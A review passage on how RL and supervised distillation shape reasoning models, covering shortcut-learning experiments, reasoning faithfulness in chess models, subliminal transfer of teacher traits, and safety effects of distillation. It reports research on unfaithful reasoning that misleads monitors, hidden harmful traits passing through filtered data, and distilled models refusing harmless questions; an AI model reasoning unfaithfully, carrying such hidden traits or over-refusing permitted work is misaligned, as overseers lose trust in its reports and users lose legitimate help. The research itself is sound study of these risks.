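This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' view of RL, because the teacher may have supplied whatever was new. The teacher's solutions also had to include reflection and several approaches, so the students may have learned to search more widely as well as to solve new kinds of problem. But the result suggests that about 60 examples can be enough to extend what RL can reach, if a developer chooses problems the model almost solves. Cai and colleagues cite controlled research that also emphasizes training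 on problems that are hard for the model but still yield some reward.

### New combinations of known steps

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure that a solution was absent from pre-training. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on a made-up language of 20 letters, with rules that replace a letter with a short string. The model can apply a rule forwards, which makes the text longer, or backwards, which makes it shorter. The pre-training data contained only chains of single-rule changes in both directions.

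In the RL stage, the model received a long string and had to shorten it to the one letter it came from. It earned a reward of 1 if it reached that letter in the required format, whether or not the intermediate steps were valid. It could write at most 256 tokens. Some problems needed more single-rule steps than would fit, so the model could solve them only by finding a shorter route. The table gives the base model's results on 16 problems of each difficulty.

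| Steps beyond the limit | Base model, pass@64 | Base model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although the problems it trained on during RL went only two steps beyond the limit. If the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems, its average success rate on them was probably below one in 10,000.

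Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check whether each step was new. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The base model would shorten "bae" in two steps, first to "bc" and then to "a". After RL, the model might go from "bae" to "a" in one step. This shortcut never appeared in pre-training, but it is valid because it combines two known steps. The model also learned to apply two rules to separate parts of a string at the same time. Any other change counted as invalid.

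At first, RL mostly improved the model's single-rule steps. Shortcuts that merged consecutive steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single-rule steps by about update 12,500. By the end of training, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts that had worked earlier rather than finding new ones by luck.

This is much stronger evidence of a new combination than a higher pass@k in mathematics. It also suggests how RL can reach a solution that the base model would almost never write in full. Easier problems may need only one or two of the solution's steps, so RL can reward those steps on the easier problems and make the full solution much more likely. In this experiment, 60% of the RL problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts.

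The zeros in the table make the result look more dramatic than it is, because the base model's usual method could not fit within the 256-token limit. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems. RL taught it to solve them in fewer steps, which is different from teaching it to solve problems it could not have solved at any length.

### Learning from failed attempts

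Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a version by repeated rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own successful rollouts. This version improved faster than the RL model at first but levelled off, while the RL model kept improving. Both models tried many shortcuts, but far more of the fine-tuned model's shortcuts were invalid.

The difference comes from the failed rollouts, which rejection sampling throws away. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed. An invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 8 of the 12 failures. Rejection sampling trains the model to copy the shortcut, since half of the successful examples contain it. In GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the total for rollouts with the shortcut is

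2 × 1.73 − 8 × 0.58 ≈ −1.2

GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely. In general, with n successes among G rollouts, the direction of the change depends on

k₊ / n − k₋ / (G − n)

where k₊ is the number of successful rollouts that contain a feature and k₋ is the number of failed ones. GRPO encourages features that are more common among successes than among failures. It can do this without knowing which step caused a rollout to succeed. The calculation ignores details such as clipping, but it shows why RL can learn from a model's own text in a way that SFT on the correct answers can't.

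Pre-training still mattered, because RL produced more shortcuts when the model had often seen several shortening steps in a row. A control model had seen about as many shortening steps overall, but fewer in unbroken chains, and it developed far fewer shortcuts during RL. The model had to learn how steps follow one another, as well as the steps themselves. This adds detail to the finding from the chess models that better pre-training improves the results of RL.

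### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues then ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B with circuits built from logical operations such as "and" and "or". They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant. The SFT examples removed one operation at a time. This worked as a kind of cold start, since it gave the model the basic steps and left RL to combine them.

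After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within its limit of 128 tokens, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut, and every step was correct.

The table shows how often the trained model used four shortcuts correctly on circuits where they applied. The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". None of the shortcuts appeared in the SFT examples.

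| Shortcut | Needed during RL? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model used the third shortcut although RL never required it. The first three shortcuts all remove the part in brackets, which has no effect because Y ⊕ Y is always false and Y ⊕ ¬Y is always true. The model seems to have learned this idea generally enough to apply it to another operation.

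The fourth row is some evidence against the idea that RL only brought back rules Qwen3 had learned in pre-training, which must have included a lot of logic. The row shows the absorption law, a standard textbook rule that the model never used. If RL had only brought back rules the model had already learned, we might expect this one to appear too.

### Steps the model could not produce

The failure with the absorption law also suggests a limit to RL, which extended a method to a closely related case but did not find one that works differently. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, a model that could only work forward never learned to work backward through RL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Hou et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models trained by RL could recombine learned skills but remained weak on tasks that needed a fundamentally different approach.

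Despite these failures, RL might still produce a new step, either by finding an extremely unlikely one by chance or by building up to it through easier problems. But the sampling settings can make some steps impossible. In the experiment with the made-up language, the model could choose only among its five most likely tokens at each position during RL, so every shortcut consisted of tokens that the model already ranked highly when it first wrote them.

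It can also be hard to decide what counts as one step. A direct change from "bae" to "a" is a new step if we look only at what the model writes, but it can also be seen as a new combination of the rules that make it valid. Separating the two in ordinary mathematics would require a different kind of experiment, because no one has a complete list of the rules a model knows.

### Training on logic and testing on mathematics

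RL can also be useful without adding new steps, if it teaches a model to apply what it knows to other kinds of problem. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a list of facts and rules with made-up words, then four statements. The model must pick the statement that follows from the list, and its proof may be many steps deep.

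They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on puzzles up to eight steps deep. They trained one copy with RL, using a reward for the correct answer, and another with SFT on complete proofs that a program had verified. Both processed about 200,000 training sequences. As controls, they trained two more copies with RL, using rewards that did not depend on the answer. The last column shows the average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics and other subjects.

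| Training | New logic puzzles | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| SFT on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| RL, reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| RL, reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| RL, random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% |

SFT gave the best results on the puzzles but halved the average score on other benchmarks, while RL raised that average by more than 6 points. The gain must have come from learning to solve the puzzles, because RL with the other two rewards brought no improvement. The gain was also larger when the training puzzles were harder. RL on puzzles up to 14 steps deep raised the average to 60.1%, but RL on puzzles with only simple "if-then" rules never raised it much above 52%.

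The SFT result is weaker evidence about reasoning traces than it seems, because the training proofs contained only the steps that worked, with no failed attempts or checking. The SFT model's answers averaged 6.6 statements, compared with 50.5 for the RL model. RL had also more than tripled answer length, from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600. The SFT model had learned to write short, direct proofs, a habit that would hurt it on competition maths. The student model in LIMO got worse in the same way after training on 100,000 short solutions. SFT on long traces, as in a cold start, might have transferred much better.

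Part of the collapse probably came from how the answers were formatted. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the SFT model scored 9.2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

RL on made-up facts can't have taught the model new mathematics, so the improvement must come from better use of what it already knew. In one example, the model had to count the values for which an equation has exactly one solution. The original model considered only one way this could happen and failed all eight attempts. The trained model looked for a second way and succeeded in seven. Looking for a second way could be a new combination of steps or a habit that the original model already had but rarely used. We can't tell which from eight failures, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all eight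 attempts about 17% of the time.

### Does SFT memorize and RL generalize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) gave this contrast a name. It concluded that SFT mostly helps on tasks like those in its training examples, while RL improves performance more widely, and later comparisons supported this. Hou and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were unfair to SFT, because an RL run may generate eight answers to every problem, while SFT often uses only one, usually from a model other than the one being trained.

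They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they used answers from Qwen3-14B, answers from the RL-trained model, or mixtures of the two. They first used one correct answer per problem, then about 138,000 answers in total, as many as RL had used. Of those 138,000 SFT answers, 71% were wrong.

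| Source of the SFT answers | One answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Using more answers helped a great deal, and the best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize even better than RL, but the lead is about one standard error and they trained each model only once, so it is safer to say that SFT matched RL.

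In this experiment, SFT caught up with RL only when many of the answers came from a model that had already been through RL. When all the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger teacher, SFT remained 7 points behind RL even with the same number of answers. The earlier contrast between SFT and RL therefore still held for a developer who distills from a stronger model. Training on text close to the student's own changed the result, and that text came from a model trained with RL. DeepSeek also found, with R1, that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model reproduced most of that model's ability in mathematics.

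The benchmarks also measure more than reasoning. About four-fifths of RL's 10-point gain came from three of the 12 tests. On one of these, MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests unreadable answers, as with GPQA in the logic experiment. RL may have generalized partly by preserving or improving the model's ability to answer in the expected format.

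### Rare methods in the training data

Hou and colleagues think training on more answers per problem helps because the answers include more rare methods. They had another model label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138, including proof by contradiction and modular arithmetic. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight answers covered 132. When they left out solutions with rare methods, the student used those methods less on new questions, and the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. This shows that the examples affect which methods a student uses, but it doesn't measure how much the rare methods contribute to the student's overall score.

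They also prove a theorem about a very simple model with one attention layer, the part of a language model that decides which earlier words matter. Each question has K correct methods, and a cue in the question points to each one. In the SFT data, one method is common and the others are rare. The test uses questions with a cue for only one method:

- After RL, the chance of a wrong answer is at most proportional to 1/K³, whichever method the question needs.
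- After SFT, the same is true for methods that make up at least 1/log K of the examples for their question.
- For methods that make up less than 1/K of the examples, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

With 100 methods, and ignoring constants, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%. This supports the claim that SFT generalizes when its examples cover the method a new question needs. But shares can't total more than 100%, so at most four of the 100 methods can reach 22%, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that SFT can match RL on all 100.

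The theorem also assumes that RL can calculate the average reward exactly, which favours RL. A real RL run has to sample answers and can miss a method the model rarely writes. In this simple model, pre-training has already linked every cue to its correct answer, so later training only has to teach the model which words to pay attention to. RL generalizes here by making known solutions more likely, without adding new ones.

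## What else do copied reasoning traces pass on?

Supervised examples also shape qualities that accuracy scores don't measure, such as the tone of a model's reasoning and how well that reasoning matches the answer. Both matter to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, for instance to catch a plan to cheat on a task before the model carries it out. Such monitoring works only if the reasoning is related to what the model does next.

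### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

DeepSeek designed the style of R1's reasoning for its users. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". For general requests, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user may need but hasn't mentioned. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* warns about unwarranted trust and says that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

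Reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it is consistent with what the model does. A trace that correctly adds the primes below 20 to get 77, then gives 75 as the answer, is readable but unfaithful. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was hard to read but could still have been faithful. DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces after the model had reached its answers, so R1 learned from a polished version of the reasoning during its cold start. A natural, careful tone is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, though the rewriting doesn't make R1's own reasoning unfaithful.

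RL with an answer checker doesn't fix the problem by itself, because it reinforces an irrelevant trace as strongly as a useful one if both end in the right answer. This can happen in mathematics, where many of the correct answers from Rahman and colleagues' Llama models came with reasoning that didn't support them.

### Two ways to prepare a chess model

An experiment from April 2026 suggests that the choice of supervised examples affects whether reasoning stays faithful during RL. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play chess, using a chess engine to write examples and judge moves. They compared two main kinds of example:

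- **Single moves.** The model sees a board and immediately gives the best move, with no reasoning.
- **Lines.** The model gives the next four to six turns of best play by both sides, then estimates how much the position will have changed in value.

Neither kind contains any prose. Dionisopoulos and colleagues added smaller amounts of other data to both, including written reasoning from a Llama model, and fine-tuned one model on about 60 million tokens of each mixture. They trained a third model on the single-move mixture and then on the line mixture. All three models then went through RL on about 16,000 problems, reasoning before they answered.

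The table gives results after RL unless marked otherwise. Move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. Reasoning quality is the average of three scores, each from 1 to 10, that GPT-OSS-120B gave the traces for how effective, efficient and faithful they were.

| Main SFT examples | Legal moves | Move quality | Reasoning quality before RL | Reasoning quality after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
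| Single moves | 98% | 0.82 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Lines | 93% | 0.75 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Single moves, then lines | 98% | 0.83 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The single-move model played somewhat better than the line model when it had to find a move unaided. Both averaged about 59% when choosing the best or worst of five given moves. But RL made the single-move model's reasoning unfaithful, while the reasoning of models trained on lines stayed largely consistent with their moves. RL was also more stable after training on lines.

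In one unfaithful trace, the single-move model considered moving its king to f2, wrote vaguely about using its rooks, and then played b2 to b3, a move it had not mentioned. The judge gave the trace 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. Made-up statements were not the whole problem, since 83% of the moves in the model's traces were legal after RL, up from 48% before. A monitor who checked only whether the statements in a trace were true would have seen an improvement.

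Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the single-move model had learned to pick a move directly and wrote its reasoning around a choice it had effectively already made. The other models may instead have learned from lines to predict what follows a move, which gave them something useful to write down. The third model's results partly support this, since adding lines preserved the quality of its reasoning without weakening its play.

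The evidence comes from one small model, and the judge is imperfect. Its faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with one human expert's and 0.43 with another's. In smaller runs, with a quarter as many SFT tokens, the average quality score fell after RL to 2.1 with single moves alone and 2.4 with lines alone, so the benefit of lines may depend on the amount of training. Still, the larger runs show that two models can play at a similar level while only one writes reasoning that a monitor could use, so developers need to measure faithfulness separately from playing strength.

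### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Examples can also pass on a teacher's preferences that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a teacher first acquires a trait, such as a preference for owls, and then writes number sequences, code or reasoning traces. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, but a student fine-tuned on the rest often acquires it anyway.

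Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, a training step that makes such a student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. This can change the student in ways unrelated to the training text.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. It used small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, whose training histories are public. Teacher models with a preference for one animal generated number sequences, and student models trained on those sequences. The table shows how often a student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase in those cases.

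| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

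The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, without any text from the teacher.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small added set. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student wrote about wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without one. The original model's rate was 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and more weakly in a Gemma model,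 but saw almost nothing in Ministral-8B.

Training on more of a teacher model's data can make its hidden traits show more clearly in the student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, told a teacher to be evil and had it write only numbers. Students trained on these numbers gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of open-ended questions with 10,000 examples and 33.7% with 40,000, compared with 2.0% for students trained on ordinary numbers. The students remained about as likely as before to begin their replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the change. A test on a small sample of the data could also have underestimated it.

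### Correct answers and attitudes to harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) distilled correct, step-by-step answers to science and other technical questions, which is much closer to ordinary practice than distilling number sequences. They first used 22 short scenarios to make two variants of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one less willing. Both variants stayed about as good as the original at reasoning and following instructions.

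Tang and Yen kept only questions that all their teachers had answered correctly, and trained separate students on each teacher's answers. They then tested the students in the role of managers who had to choose between an operational goal and avoiding harm to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
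|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The teacher's attitude passed to students with different base models, including Granite, which comes from another company. This fits the point in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that transfer between unrelated models is possible when the questions cover many subjects. The attitude transferred even though every answer had passed a check for correctness. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher scored slightly higher on new technical questions than the harm-avoiding teacher's student.

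Part of the signal came from a small share of the tokens. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have continued the answer with different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the difference between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce the gap overall.

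Other remedies also fell short. Having a different model reword the answers changed the size of the difference but never removed it. Further training on preferred and rejected answers made students avoid harm more often, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided it less often than the original teacher's students. On-policy distillation also passed on the teachers' attitudes.

These teachers were artificial, and the effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral model as the teacher. It also didn't consistently change whether students complied with openly harmful requests. The experiment shows that correct reasoning can pass a difference between teachers on to their students, but it doesn't measure how large such differences are between the teachers developers normally use.

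### Refusals after reasoning training

Reasoning distillation can also affect safety without any hidden signal. Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning on harmless data can make the model less likely to refuse them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites four 2025 studies that found that reasoning models trained without any reasoning about safety were less safe than the models they started from.

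Results for distilled models are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from R1 with their original model families. Harmful responses fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, but the three other safety scores fell by 1 to 5 points.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on a wider range of behaviour. They treated SFT on reasoning traces and distillation as separate groups, although one model in the SFT group, from the s1 project, also learned from a teacher's traces.

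| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | SFT on traces | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 32.0% |
| Leaks of private data after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 88.2% | 49.7% |

The distilled models protected private data much better but gave more stereotyped answers and refused far more harmless questions. On prompts designed to get around refusals, Kini and colleagues' safety score fell from 80% for instruction-tuned models to 20% for distilled ones. Harmful answers fell on the Chinese tests, however, so the effect of distillation on safety seems to depend on the test and the model chosen for comparison. For example, DeepSeek distilled R1 into the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, so comparing that student with an instruction-tuned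 model would partly measure safety training the student never had.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's safe answers doesn't necessarily make the student safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a student fine-tuned on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. The paper attributes this to risky patterns in R1's reasoning, such as hesitating over whether to help or adding dangerous details. Sometimes a trace ends with a decision to refuse but the answer helps anyway, so a monitor who read only the trace would wrongly judge the response safe.

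Distilled students may also commit to an outcome too early. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the first sentence of reasoning sometimes determined whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 would refuse. Opening sentences with similar meanings led to consistently different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually over the trace. The paper suggests that imitation may give a student the form of deliberation without its full function. The two models differ in many other ways, so distillation may not be the cause. Still, the result resembles Jiang and colleagues' finding that a student model trained on medical reasoning learned to write like an expert while making more factual errors in its steps.

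### Does mixing teachers dilute inherited traits?

Mixing could weaken a trait by reducing the share of examples that carry it, or it could expose the student to several unwanted traits at once. There is some evidence for both.

When Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, the student avoided harm more often, with no significant change in accuracy. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) cite work in which mixing teachers with different biases inhibited transfer. In their own test, adding data from a trusted model reduced the trait but also reduced what the student learned.

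Dong and colleagues gave one teacher two preferences, one for an animal and one for a plant. Students picked up the preference listed first in the teacher's instructions more strongly, but the weaker one became clearer as the dataset grew. When the researchers combined data from teachers given the preferences in opposite orders, students picked up both more evenly. So adding a second source can weaken one trait, but a large dataset can still pass on several.

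Researchers don't yet appear to have tested what happens when traces from several independently developed models go into one cold start and RL follows, which is the case that matters most for reasoning datasets. The chess results suggest that a result measured before RL might not hold after it.

Some remedies could also leave a model less prepared for RL. Prasanna and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples reduced the transfer of an animal preference while keeping the gains in mathematics. Dong and colleagues found that traits became clearer with more distinct examples, rather than with more training overall. But in Kang and colleagues' experiments, heavy repetition during SFT made models worse starting points for RL.

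Hidden transfer is also a concern in the multi-teacher pipelines of 2026. Tang and colleagues found it to be strongest when teacher and student share a starting point, as most of Nemotron 3.5 Super's teachers did with their student. NVIDIA trained those teachers itself, so it can test them for unwanted traits before distillation, but a developer who downloads a pooled dataset may not know which models to test.

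### Tracing where reasoning came from

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that student models picked up destructive habits from filtered examples of agents at work. In one setting, unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points, though results varied widely between training runs. The paper argues that if a trait can pass through correct and harmless text, reading the dataset won't reveal it, so a safety assessment also has to consider which model was the teacher. It recommends testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations rather than relying on inspecting the data.

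That is hard to do with a pooled dataset. A label may name the model that wrote the final text, but several others may have contributed, as they did to R1's cold-start traces and to CoRD's. A teacher may also have been trained on another model's outputs. One of CoRD's teachers was a Qwen model distilled from R1, so R1 can influence a dataset that contains nothing it wrote. Rejection sampling then removes many of the original answers, and with them some evidence of how each teacher behaves.

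Developers can sometimes identify a teacher model from its student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares the grammatical patterns of students and candidate teachers, such as common sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters reproduced their own teacher's patterns more than those of other candidates, in both mathematics and conversation. The method worked in controlled experiments with a known list of candidates. Identification would be much harder if a student had five teachers or if its teacher was missing from the list.

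Another approach is to look for the trait without knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune a student on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change in its parameters that appears every time. Because the datasets cover different subjects but carry the same hidden trait, the common change should reflect the trait. Developers can then amplify that change to see what it does, or remove it. The method recovered animal preferences in students that shared their teacher's base model. It needs data from a single teacher, so developers would have to separate a pooled dataset by source before using it.

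Even a clear resemblance between two models doesn't prove that one developer deliberately trained on the other's outputs. DeepSeek's base model, for example, may have learned from OpenAI models' answers on ordinary web pages. Two developers who train on the same web pages or download the same open dataset could also produce similar models without using each other's outputs. Settling the question would require records of how each company collected its data, which outsiders rarely see.
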